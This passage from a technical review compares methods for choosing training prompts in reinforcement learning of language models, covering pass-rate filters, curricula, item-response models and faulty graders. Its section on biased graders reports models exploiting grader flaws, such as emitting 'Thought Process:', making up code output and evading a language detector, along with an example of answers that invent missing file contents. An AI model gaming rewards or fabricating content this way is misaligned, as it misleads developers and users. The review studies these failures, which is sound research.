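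The two measures differ because a program may have to generate several batches of answers to get one batch of mixed groups, and generation usually takes most of the computing time. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, point out that results for dynamic sampling are reported in learning steps. The number of sampling steps is normally a multiple of the number of learning steps, for example five times as many.

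### Filtering by measured pass rate

Bae, Hong and colleagues tested filtering directly in *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*. They gave Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, a short round of supervised training, then trained it with GRPO on mathematics problems, using 16 rollouts on each of 16 prompts per update. One run used every prompt's group of rollouts, while the others discarded groups whose pass rates fell outside a band and drew more prompts until the batch was full.

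| Groups kept | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| All (plain GRPO) | 26.3 |
| All except unanimous groups | 27.3 |
| Pass rate 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| Pass rate 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| Pass rate 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| Pass rate 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

Removing the unanimous groups added one point, and narrowing the band added almost three more. On the 7-billion-parameter version of the model, plain GRPO scored 39.6, removing unanimous groups gave 39.9, and using the band from 0.3 to 0.7 gave 41.8. The paper's headline gain of 12 points is this larger model's improvement on one benchmark, AMC, over its score before reinforcement learning. Its AMC gain over plain GRPO is 4.8 points.

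Some of these differences could be luck. Bae and colleagues also tried dropping only the all-fail groups, which gave 24.9, and only the all-pass groups, which gave 24.2. Both scores are below plain GRPO's. But plain GRPO learns almost nothing from either kind of group, except through a separate reward for correct formatting, so replacing some of them with fresh groups shouldn't lower the score by one or two points. The smaller model's largest gain on a single benchmark, 10 points on the AIME competition, amounts to three problems out of 30.

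Their theoretical argument for the middle of the range applies only under some conditions. They compare the starting model with the best model attainable under a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from it. They claim that the distance between the two is at least p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the pass rate, and this formula peaks at p = 0.5. But the formula is an approximation for large β, not a true minimum. At p = 0.5 and β = 1, the distance is 0.120, which is below the claimed minimum of 0.125. When β is small, the distance peaks at a pass rate of about β, so a penalty of 0.1 would favour prompts that the model passes about 10% of the time.

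With the narrowest band, the model passed plain GRPO's best validation score in fewer than half the updates. Filtering also saved wall-clock time, but the narrowest band could make training take longer overall because it needed so many rollouts. With 16 rollouts, a group's pass rate falls between 0.4 and 0.6 only if seven, eight or nine of them pass. A prompt with a true pass rate of exactly one half lands in that range 55% of the time, compared with 92% for the band from 0.3 to 0.7.

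Filtering once, before training, takes much less compute than filtering online. When Bae and colleagues filtered prompts this way using a stronger model's pass rates, the average score rose from 26.3 with no filter to 28.4, about half the gain from the best online filter. Using the starting model's own pass rates gave no improvement.

### What the discarded rollouts cost

Suppose a program keeps sampling answers to one prompt until it has both a pass and a fail. The first rollout passes with probability p, after which the program waits for an average of 1/(1 − p) more rollouts to see a fail. If the first rollout fails, the wait for a pass averages 1/p. The expected total is

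1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

The formula gives 3 rollouts at a pass rate of 0.5, about 10 at 0.1 or 0.9, and 100 at 0.01. Xu and Ding use it to criticise dynamic sampling, but the formula describes the version that resamples the same prompt. *DAPO*'s version draws new prompts instead, so its overhead depends on the full mix of prompts. If 44% of groups are unanimous, as Bay and Yearick calculated for Big-Math, *DAPO*'s version needs about 1.8 times as many rollouts as plain GRPO.

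Measured overheads are higher. Okonkwo and colleagues counted 2.94 times as many rollouts for a 1.5B model and 2.41 times for a 7B model. Kong, Guo and colleagues, in *Rethinking the Sampling Criteria in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, found that dynamic sampling made training 2.33 times slower. Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *FADE*, instead gave dynamic sampling and plain GRPO the same total number of rollouts.

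| Comparison | Model | Held equal | Plain GRPO | Dynamic sampling | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Updates | 44.1 | 45.5 | 2.33 × time |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Updates | 34.8 | 36.5 | 2.94 × rollouts |
| Okonkwo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Updates | 44.1 | 45.7 | 2.41 × rollouts |
| Duncun and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Rollouts | 37.0 | 38.8 | 1 × rollouts |
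| Duncun and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B | Rollouts | 12.9 | 13.9 | 1 × rollouts |

Dynamic sampling discards unanimous groups, but it doesn't change the expected number of mixed groups in a given number of rollouts on randomly drawn prompts. Plain GRPO spreads those mixed groups over more updates, each noisier. In the comparisons that gave both methods the same number of updates, the model trained with dynamic sampling therefore learned from two or three times as many mixed groups, and a gain of about one and a half points is small for that much extra data.

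This advantage disappears when every method uses the same number of rollouts, but dynamic sampling still leads, perhaps because its updates are steadier. It isn't clear how closely the budgets match. Duncun and colleagues report a total of 1.44 million rollouts for every method, but their breakdown (450 steps of 256 prompts, with an average of eight rollouts per prompt) comes to 0.92 million.

Xu and Ding's algorithm avoids unanimous groups by drawing one rollout per prompt and comparing its reward with a running estimate of that prompt's pass rate, so every rollout can contribute. Qwen3-8B scored 3.4 points higher on five hard mathematics benchmarks when trained with this algorithm than with GRPO. The score counted the most common of 32 answers to each problem. The algorithm also favours contested prompts and normalises advantages differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of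 prompt choice.

### Choosing prompts before generating answers

A program has to recognise unpromising prompts early to get more mixed groups from the same number of rollouts. *SPEED-RL* (2025) generates four to eight rollouts on each prompt and completes the group only if those rollouts show that the prompt is contested. This screening removes many hard prompts that would have produced a mixed result in a full group. At a pass rate of 0.1, four rollouts include both a pass and a fail 34% of the time, compared with 81% for 16 rollouts.

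*CurES* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates each prompt's pass rate, p, from running counts and chooses prompts with a probability that rises with √(p(1 − p)). The paper derives this quantity as an upper limit on how much one update of restricted size can improve the pass rate. It also gives more rollouts to prompts with noisier gradients. After equal numbers of training steps, CurES beat GRPO by 3.3 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and by 4.8 on the 7B version, and it reached GRPO's best score on one benchmark in 5.5 times fewer steps.

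Those steps don't include all the computation. Zeng and colleagues divide the training problems into 15 subsets and generate four answers to every prompt in a subset before training on it. They then train for ten steps with a budget of 8,192 rollouts per step. If a subset holds more than about 20,000 prompts, the preliminary answers outnumber the ones used for training. The benefit of CurES also depends on the algorithm. With REINFORCE++, which computes advantages differently, the 7B model scored 50.2 without CurES and 49.6 with it.

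When Okonkwo and colleagues reran CurES with the same updates and rollouts as GRPO, its gains were much smaller, at 0.8 points on the 1.5B model and 0.9 on the 7B model. They used different training problems, so this isn't an exact replication, and developers of a new method have little incentive to tune competing methods. Still, six existing methods that choose prompts without extra rollouts all beat plain GRPO in these tests, by 0.3 to 1.6 points. Okonkwo and colleagues' own method gained 2.1 points on the smaller model at the same budget.

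*Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, ICLR 2026) presents a method, PCL, that trains a second model to predict pass rates and picks prompts with predictions near 50%. In experiments across several models and datasets, prompts with a pass rate of about 50% gave the fastest improvement per sample. PCL either scored highest or reached comparable scores in much less training time. The reported speed-ups of 12.1 and 16.9 times apply only to finding suitable prompts, compared with finding them by generating rollouts, and not to training as a whole.

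Other groups' results for PCL are mixed. *Actor-Curator* (2026) describes it as competitive with recent curriculum methods, though the paper's own method reached higher peak scores on Qwen2.5-3B within 100 steps. When Duncun and colleagues ran PCL with equal numbers of rollouts, it scored 35.0 on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, two points below plain GRPO, and 13.4 on Llama-3.2-1B, half a point above it. They attribute the poor result to predictions that became inaccurate as the model moved away from its starting point, so accurate prediction may matter more than the exact target.

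### Modelling ability and difficulty during training

Item response theory is another way to predict pass rates. Kong and colleagues use Rasch's curve, which leaves out discrimination. Their method, Competence-Difficulty Alignment Sampling (CDAS), assigns a competence C to the model and a difficulty D to each prompt, and predicts the pass rate from C − D.

Each time a prompt comes up, CDAS subtracts the actual pass rate from the predicted one. The prompt's difficulty is the average of these differences so far, and the model's competence is minus the average difficulty of all prompts. CDAS then draws half of the next batch from prompts whose difficulty is just above the model's competence and half from those just below it.

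CDAS uses the curve but doesn't fit it to the data. A fitted model would keep adjusting the difficulty D until the predictions matched the results. CDAS averages the errors instead, so part of each error remains. If the model's competence C is 0, a prompt that it never solves settles at D = 0.40, where the formula still predicts a 40% pass rate. When the values settle, a prompt whose difficulty equals the model's competence has a pass rate of 0.5 − C, which is one half only if C is 0. The difficulties are therefore useful for ranking prompts but not for predicting pass rates.

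The ranking seems to be enough to improve training. After 110 steps on Qwen2.5-7B, CDAS averaged 45.9 on six benchmarks, compared with 44.1 for random selection and 45.5 for dynamic sampling. CDAS used as many rollouts per step as random selection and took about as long, so its 1.8-point gain over random selection holds per rollout as well as per update. The reported 57% reduction in time per step is relative to dynamic sampling. On a coding benchmark, CDAS and dynamic sampling both scored about 18%, and random selection scored 15%.

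*Staying in the Sweet Spot* (2025) changes a prompt's difficulty instead of choosing among prompts. Its method, SEELE, shows the model part of a solution as a hint. Longer hints raise the pass rate until all the critical steps are visible, after which more text has no effect. SEELE fits a three-parameter item response curve to pass rate against hint length, then uses the curve to choose a hint length that gives a suitable difficulty. In a check on 100 problems, with 100 answers at each hint length, the curve could reproduce all the observed patterns.

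SEELE therefore estimates a slope for each prompt, but this slope measures how quickly the pass rate rises as the hint gets longer, whereas discrimination measures how quickly it rises as the model improves. A problem with one decisive step would have a steep slope even if its pass rate hardly changed during training.

FADE, which Duncun and colleagues published in November 2026, uses more of the theory. With 150,000 prompts and batches of 256, random sampling selects each prompt about once every 590 steps. By then, the prompt's last measured pass rate is badly out of date, because the model's ability changes quickly. The relative difficulty of two similar problems changes slowly, so FADE estimates ability and relative difficulty separately.

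1. Before training, a frozen text-embedding model converts each prompt's wording into numbers. FADE compresses these into 32 coordinates, z, which stay fixed.
2. The model's ability is a vector θ, also with 32 entries, and each prompt has a single difficulty b. The predicted log-odds of a pass are z·θ − b, where z·θ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results.
3. At each step, FADE multiplies the old estimate of θ by 0.82 and increases its uncertainty. Without new results, the estimate would halve in three or four steps. Difficulties keep their evidence for much longer.
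4. After the rollouts, a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy measurements, updates θ from the whole batch's pass counts. Prompts whose outcomes were nearly certain count for less. FADE then adjusts b for the prompts in the batch.
5. The new θ changes the predictions for all the other prompts. If z·θ rises from 1 to 2 for a prompt with b = 1, its predicted pass rate rises from 50% to 73%, even though the model hasn't attempted it again.
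6. FADE calculates each prompt's chance of producing a mixed group and adds a bonus for uncertainty. The training program uses this score, or the predicted pass rate, to choose prompts or decide how many rollouts each one gets.

In multidimensional item response theory, z would contain the prompt's discriminations. FADE takes them from the text embeddings instead of estimating them from passes and fails, so two problems with almost the same wording get almost the same discriminations, even if one has a wrong answer key. Training results can change only the prompt's difficulty.

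The embeddings seem to carry some information about which prompts improve together. In one test, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 45.5 with the full method, 43.5 with random numbers in place of z, and 43.4 without the ability vector. FADE also ranked prompts by pass rate more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between predicted and measured pass rates, compared with 0.69 for CDAS and 0.51 for PCL.

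Duncun and colleagues used FADE's predictions in four existing methods for choosing prompts or dividing up rollouts. Average scores rose by 1.8 to 2.9 points on the Qwen model and by 1.3 to 1.8 on the Llama model. These gains come from the developers' own runs, and the budget is unclear, as described above. With FADE's predictions, PCL reached 37.9 on the Qwen model, less than a point above plain GRPO.

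### Is an intermediate pass rate informative?

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient RLVR Training via Weighted Mutual Information Data Selection*, object that a prompt can have an intermediate pass rate without being informative. Their method, InSight, keeps an estimate m of each prompt's pass rate together with the amount of evidence n behind it, where n is 2 for a new prompt. One more rollout reduces the variance of the estimate by an expected

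m(1 − m)/(n + 1)².

At an estimated pass rate of 0.5, the reduction is 0.028 for a new prompt but only 0.000025 when n is 100. A rule based only on the pass rate would rank the two prompts equally. InSight multiplies a measure of the information still to be gained by a weight that favours intermediate pass rates.

The information here is about the prompt's pass rate, whereas item information is about the model's ability. A prompt is no less useful for training when its pass rate is already known. If that rate is known to be one half, an observer learns nothing new about it from further rollouts, but nearly all of the prompt's groups will still produce an update. Uncertainty matters indirectly, because finding the contested prompts requires trying ones whose pass rates are uncertain.

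The experiments support this narrower reading. On planning and mathematics tasks, none of the three models tested did better when trained on the prompts with the least evidence than on prompts chosen at random. For the 7B model, the average score was 63.9 with random selection, 64.6 with selection by estimated pass rate alone, and 65.0 with InSight. Dynamic sampling, which uses much more computation to measure the pass rates, averaged 66.2.

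On general-reasoning benchmarks, the gains were smaller. MoPPS, an earlier method that aims for pass rates near 50%, scored within 0.4 points of random selection on all three models. InSight gained 0.5 to 1.0 points. Zhou and colleagues suggest that noisier outcomes make estimated pass rates less reliable on these tasks.

### Curricula with little or no effect

A curriculum presents training problems in a planned order, usually from easy to hard. If the problems get harder at the rate the model improves, more of the prompts should be contested when the model trains on them. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* (2026) tested curricula on deductive reasoning and found no consistent gain over uniform sampling. The result held across datasets, models and curricula, and for both GRPO and supervised fine-tuning. Differences between curricula were negligible compared with the effect of training.

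In *Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026), the best order for training prompts depended on the task. An easy-to-hard curriculum did best on Sudoku, with 20.5% accuracy compared with 16.4% for random order. On synthetic arithmetic problems, the curriculum and random order were almost equal (35.0% and 35.3%), and a mixed schedule reached 39.0%. On coding, random order did best, with 60.7% compared with 58.0% for the curriculum.

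Li, Chen and Lu (2026) compared fixed and moving pass-rate bands in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem and three random seeds. One run trained only on problems the model currently passed three to five times out of eight. A staged run began with easier problems and moved to harder bands when progress stopped.

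| Training | Mean test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 64.4% | 0.3 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 65.2% | 0.2 |
| Always 3–5 passes out of 8 | 64.5% | 0.2 |
| Staged, at the 2–4 band | 65.9% | 0.8 |
| Staged, after 100 more updates at the 1–3 band | 64.1% | 0.5 |

Staying with the most evenly contested problems brought no real benefit over plain GRPO. Moving to slightly harder problems helped, but moving to even harder ones lost the gain, and this happened with all three seeds. For the runs in the first three rows, Li and colleagues report the best test score at any checkpoint, which inflates their scores. They chose the staged run's checkpoint using separate problems, so the comparison probably understates that run's advantage.

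However, no run stayed in the 2–4 band from the start, so the experiment can't separate the effect of harder problems from the effect of raising difficulty gradually. The final decline may be partly regression to the mean, since each run entered the hardest band from its best checkpoint so far. Weak gradients are an unlikely cause, because under GRPO a group with one pass in eight still has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group.

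### What could reconcile the results

A filter replaces unanimous groups with mixed ones, while a curriculum typically presents the same prompts in a different order. If training continues long enough, a better order may speed up learning without changing the final accuracy. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* compares accuracy at the end of training, so it could miss an early advantage.

Curricula also tend to rely on fixed measures of difficulty, such as the number of blanks in a Sudoku grid, which may not track the model's current pass rate. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, a curriculum based on the dataset's difficulty labels gained only 0.35 points over random selection. Li and colleagues found that only 21% of the problems that began in the middle band were still there at the end of a plain GRPO run. Yet their fixed order beat a middle band that they kept up to date, so stale difficulty estimates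 can't fully explain these results.

The possible gain also depends on how much of the batch the run would otherwise waste. Raising the share of mixed groups from 45% to 90% doubles the useful part of a batch, but raising it from 80% to 90% increases it by only an eighth. A developer who has already removed the easiest and hardest prompts has less to gain from choosing among the rest.

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) describes a case where training order should matter a great deal. In its theoretical model, a curriculum saves samples if and only if the stages together are no harder, up to a constant factor, than learning the final task directly. Suppose a solution needs five independent steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time. A full solution would appear about once in 100,000 attempts. If the model could learn the steps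 one at a time, the first success at each stage would take about ten attempts. This advantage largely disappears when the starting model already solves the final task fairly often.

Random variation probably explains some of the disagreement too. GSM8K's test set has 1,319 problems, so an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Many of the reported gains are about that size, and some come from a single training run.

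The best pass rate among contested prompts also varied between experiments. Bae and colleagues got their best average with a band of pass rates centred on 0.5, while Li and colleagues did better with somewhat harder prompts. Zhou and colleagues tried weights centred on 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. On their two smaller models, 0.3 was best overall, but on the 7B model the choice hardly mattered. A prompt's pass rate determines how often its group is mixed and how heavily that group counts, but not whether what the model learns from it carries over to other problems.

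## Do two prompts with the same pass rate teach equally well?

One prompt may teach the intended behaviour while another with the same pass rate teaches nothing, or something the developer doesn't want. The pass rate and the group size determine how often a group contains both passing and failing rollouts, but what the model learns from that group depends on how the passing rollouts differ from the failing ones.

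Suppose a developer wants to train a model to be honest, and a user asks it for a summary of a file that doesn't exist. Half of the model's answers say so, and the other half invent the contents. Each of the four graders below passes half of all the answers.

| What the grader rewards | Honest answers that pass | Invented answers that pass | Average effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying that the file is missing | 100% | 0% | More honesty |
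| Nothing (it flips a coin) | 50% | 50% | None |
| A cheerful tone, equally common in both kinds of answer | 50% | 50% | More cheerfulness |
| Length, where invented answers are usually longer | 20% | 80% | More invention |

With groups of eight, each of the four graders gives a mix of passes and failures 99% of the time, so dynamic sampling and pass-rate filters would treat the prompt the same under each. The prompt's discrimination on honesty is strong when the grader checks for the missing file, zero when it flips a coin or rewards tone, and negative when it rewards length. The tone grader discriminates on cheerfulness instead.

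As the model's ability rises, a prompt's pass rate climbs if its discrimination is positive, stays at 50% if the grader flips a coin, and falls if its discrimination is negative.

### How coin flips fill the batch

A small share of badly graded prompts can become a large share of the groups that a model learns from. In this example, the pool has 1,000 prompts, and the model samples a group of eight responses to each. The grader marks responses to 900 prompts correctly and passes each response to the other 100 with a 50% chance, regardless of its quality. The last column weights each mixed group by σ, the factor that scales its GRPO update.

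| Pass rate of sound prompts | Mixed groups, sound | Mixed groups, coin-flip | Coin-flip share of mixed groups | Coin-flip share of GRPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 893 | 99 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.9 | 513 | 99 | 16% | 20% |
| 0.95 | 303 | 99 | 25% | 30% |
| 0.99 | 70 | 99 | 59% | 67% |

The coin-flip prompts' share grows as the model masters the sound prompts, because more of the sound prompts' groups then contain only passes. The model can't get better at the coin-flip prompts, so their groups stay as mixed as before. The formula is symmetric, so the share is also 25% when the model passes the sound prompts only 5% of the time, as it might at the start of a run on hard problems.

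Dynamic sampling doesn't change the share of mixed groups that are coin-flip groups, but it does change how many the model trains on. Plain GRPO would update on 99 coin-flip groups from one pass through this pool. Dynamic sampling keeps drawing prompts until it has a full batch of mixed groups, so a batch of 1,000 would contain 588 coin-flip groups when the sound prompts have a pass rate of 0.99.

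Occasional grading errors have a milder version of this effect. If a grader rejects one right answer in ten at random, a prompt that the model always answers correctly stays at a pass rate of 0.9. 57% of its groups are then mixed, and every failure in those groups is a grading error.

In *GradAlign*, Yang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a harsher version of the example. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems and replaced the rewards on half the prompts with coin flips. One run chose the prompts whose measured pass rates were closest to 50%. Coin-flip prompts made up 82% of its selection at the start and 87% after 100 steps. On held-out competition problems, that model scored 15.2%, compared with 37.2% for a run that chose prompts at random. This is close to the worst case, because coin-flip rewards have an expected pass rate of exactly 50%. Selecting from a wider range of pass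 rates would have included more of the prompts with unaltered rewards.

### Why random grading has no consistent direction

A rollout's contribution to the update is its gradient direction times its advantage. When the grader assigns rewards by coin flip, the advantage is independent of the rollout's content, so the expected contribution is the average advantage times the average direction, both of which are zero.

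Each update still moves the model. In an evenly split group of eight, the algorithm makes four answers more likely and four less likely, and luck determines which. Over many groups, these updates mostly cancel. If they are equally strong and independent, 100 updates in random directions move the model about as far as 10 in the same direction.

Most faulty graders are partly right. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) summarises such a grader by J, the share of right answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes. A perfect grader has J = 1 and a coin flip has J = 0. If errors depend only on whether an answer is right, they multiply the slope of the item curve by J, so a noisy grader has the same effect as lower discrimination. A grader that misjudges 10% of answers in each direction has J = 0.8. For a prompt with a 50% pass rate, it keeps 0.8², or 64%, of the information,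 which matches the 36% loss calculated earlier.

In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of GRPO, accuracy rises when J is positive, drifts when J is zero, and falls when J is negative. Random grading errors slow learning without changing where it ends. The slowdown is greatest near mastery. With a perfect grader, the share of wrong answers eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but if the grader sometimes rejects right answers, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/t. Rad and colleagues also added artificial grading errors while training a small language model to write Python programs, and its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted.

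Actual runs have limited time, so a delay can lower the final score. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders. In the Python experiments, runs with J = 0.3 scored 16.0 when most errors were rejected right answers and 14.6 when most were accepted wrong ones. Runs with clean rewards scored 20.8. J therefore doesn't fully predict the final score, even when errors are random.

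The review also describes an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, close to the 75.9% it reached with correct rewards. The reversed questions had negative discrimination, but the other 60% outweighed them, as test theory would predict if all the questions draw on one ability. Tolerance varies between models, though, and Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards.

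Reversing the rewards of whole groups seems to do less damage than reversing those of individual rollouts. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi cover, reversing up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rollouts lowered them by three to five. Unanimous groups may explain this. If eight rollouts all pass and the grader reverses all eight rewards, the group is still unanimous and has no effect. If the grader reverses only one, the group becomes mixed and the wrong reward affects training.

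### When random rewards seem to help

In a well-known result that appears to contradict all this, training with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also cites experiments in which random rewards brought no consistent improvement.

Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations, and the question is still open. The first is that GRPO's clipping may favour answers the model already finds likely, so random rewards would still push it in a consistent direction. The second is that the model may have seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it can reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The third is that stronger models may gain more from this kind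 of training.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that the effect of random rewards depends on how varied the prompts are. When they trained OLMo 3, an open model, with random rewards on 10,000 varied prompts, its outputs became much more random after about 400 steps, and its scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following all collapsed. When they used only 100 mathematics prompts, its outputs became slightly less random. Its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 86% to about 32%, but its general knowledge score fell only from 65% to 62%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, improved on mathematics when trained on a narrow set of prompts.

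One suggested explanation is that common answers collect more of the chance rewards, so repetition on a few prompts strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. That can't be the whole explanation for an algorithm with a group baseline, because common answers also collect more of the chance penalties. Clipping, or luck that builds up over many repetitions, would have to explain why the updates favor common answers. Random rewards can still do harm when the average update is zero.

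### Graders that reward the wrong thing

A biased grader pushes the model in the same direction in every group, so its effects add up. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared biased and random grading errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With a correct grader, the paper's two main models improved from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors mostly delayed this improvement.

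They then made the grader accept any answer that contained a chosen word. With "Certainly", accuracy stopped rising at 64.3%, and the model mostly produced normal working with a polite opening. Rewarding "python" taught the model to write code and then make up the code's output, and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training.

To predict these outcomes, Egashira and colleagues average the advantages that a correct grader would have given to all the starting model's rollouts containing the rewarded pattern. They call this average the pattern's conditional advantage. Common patterns tended to produce a plateau when the value was positive and a collapse when it was negative. Rare patterns with a negative value died out before they could do harm. Like the sign of an item's discrimination, the sign of the conditional advantage shows whether earning the reward is positively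 or negatively related to the intended ability.

The plateaus come partly from groups in which every answer got the same grade. When the grader accepted answers that were close to the right number, it was passing almost every wrong answer by about step 50. In nearly all groups, every answer then passed, and learning stalled even though the models were still making mistakes.

A low error rate didn't guarantee good results. In one test, a grader that accepted near misses on only one side of the right number gave worse results than one that accepted them on both sides, even though it let through only half the range of wrong answers. The difference was especially large for OLMo, and the cause was probably that the model learned to overestimate or underestimate. J doesn't measure this kind of bias. In the missing-file example, the coin flip and the tone grader both have J = 0 for honesty, but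 only the tone grader changes the model's behaviour in a particular direction.

Rejecting correct answers did less damage, because the model could learn to avoid the rejections. When the grader marked every English answer wrong, Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo repeated English words until the language detector no longer classified the text as English. Accuracy still improved in both cases, but later.

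Wrong answer keys are a more ordinary source of bias. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using its own earlier wrong answers as the answer keys. They first cleaned the data, because 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers in an earlier study's dataset were right. With wrong keys on every problem, accuracy was 8.5 to 10 points lower than with correct keys, and about the same or lower than when the grader checked only the answer's format. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 at 100%.

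Such keys are especially problematic for methods that favour contested prompts. The model sometimes gives the key's wrong answer, so the prompt produces mixed groups in which the responses that pass are wrong. With half the keys wrong, dynamic sampling and four other changes to GRPO all did about as well as plain GRPO and scored more than three points lower on MATH-500 than training on clean data.

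Zhu and Kang also tried random numbers as answer keys, which left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it started. This differs from grading at random because a right answer matches a random key only by coincidence, so almost every answer that passes is wrong and J is slightly negative.

A moderate number of wrong answer keys may do little harm. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced up to 30% of the keys with the model's most frequent wrong answer, and in most settings test scores stayed close to those from training with clean keys. But on one mathematics dataset, Llama's training rewards rose almost equally fast regardless of how many keys were wrong, so a rising pass rate on the training prompts is poor evidence that the grader is reliable.

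Models also learn to exploit biases that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge model that tended to approve answers with a reasoning-style opening. After a model trained against this judge, 94% of its outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. By contrast, incomplete test suites for short programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points and changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The model could learn to trigger the judges' errors, but it apparently found no general way to exploit the gaps in the tests.

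### Prompts that respond to training

A developer can't read discrimination off one checkpoint, but can watch which pass rates rise as the model trains. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solvability*, call this response a task's learnability. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 2,048 mathematics problems for 20 passes through the data and sorted the problems into six types by their reward curves:

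- Stable problems improved steadily by more than 0.4.
- Sluggish problems improved more slowly or less evenly.
- Ineffective problems stayed roughly flat.
- Mastered problems were near the ceiling from the start.
- Unlearned problems stayed near zero.
- Forgetting problems got worse.

The types were fairly reproducible. Two further runs used samples of 512 problems, 256 of which appeared in both. On the shared problems, Cohen's kappa was 0.776, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

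Zhou and colleagues count the stable, sluggish and, somewhat oddly, ineffective problems as learnable, which together made up about 41% of the pool. Training on only these problems reached the same final accuracy as training on the full pool, in 3.6 times fewer steps. However, dropping the mastered and unlearned problems also removes most of the unanimous groups, so a good pass-rate filter might achieve much of the same speed-up.

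A second experiment controls for this. It divided larger pools of problems into thirds by initial pass rate, then split each third into two halves with matching pass rates, one with the problems that had gained most in a short trial run and one with those that had gained least. It then trained a model on each half.

| Domain | Average initial pass rate | Accuracy after training on small-gain half | Accuracy after training on large-gain half |
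|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.2% | 33.8% | 43.4% |
| Mathematics | 17% | 36.1% | 39.1% |
| Mathematics | 68% | 38.7% | 39.8% |
| Logic | 0% | 12.4% | 15.2% |
| Logic | 0.7% | 13.4% | 15.0% |
| Logic | 47% | 19.4% | 19.8% |

The large-gain half did better every time, so the initial pass rate alone doesn't determine a prompt's value. But the biggest gap is among mathematics problems that the model almost never solved at first, and the pass rate may still be the main reason for that gap. In the trial run, the small-gain half rose to an average of about 1.6% and the large-gain half to about 11%. With 16 rollouts, a prompt at 1.6% gives a mixed group 23% of the time, and one at 11% does so 84% of the time. The comparisons in which both halves were contested from the start are the fairest tests of discrimination, and their gaps are 3.0, 1.1 and 0.4 points.

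Classifying prompts by full reward curves requires the very training run that the developer wants to shorten. Zhou and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper estimate called TrajVal. It trains a copy of the model on 512 prompts, measures every prompt in the pool before and after, and computes

score = (1 − early pass rate) × gain,

with losses counted as zero. The main run then draws high-scoring prompts more often. Most of the pool isn't among the 512, so a gain usually reflects something that carried over from other prompts rather than a memorised answer. That makes it a better stand-in for discrimination than a prompt's progress while the model trains on it.

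TrajVal improved peak accuracy over random selection by 0.8 to 2.1 points across two domains and two model sizes. On mathematics with the smaller model, accuracy rose 1.4 points, from 39.7% to 41.1%. A version that used only the early pass rate reached 40.8%, so knowing how prompts respond added only 0.3 points to the peak. It made more difference to speed. The full score matched random selection's best result after 66% of the steps, while the simpler version needed 86%.

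A prompt whose pass rate rises sharply may also soon stop being useful. Ellison and colleagues compare a prompt whose pass rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 with one that rises from 0.55 to 0.92. TrajVal's formula scores the second slightly higher. Their own method, Aperture, scores the first much higher, because groups of eight attempts will continue to include both passes and failures at 0.20 but will often all pass at 0.92. Aperture raised the smaller model's mathematics accuracy from 37.7% to 39.5%, about the same gain as TrajVal's. However, it forecasts future disagreement among attempts, so it could not detect a prompt that rewards the wrong trait.

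### Comparing a prompt with the rest of the pool

Test makers check an item by correlating it with the total score. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, do something similar across training time. They train on the whole pool, record each prompt's average reward r in every epoch, and compare it with the pool's average R:

score = 1 − (sum over epochs of (r − R)²) / (sum over epochs of (1 − R)²).

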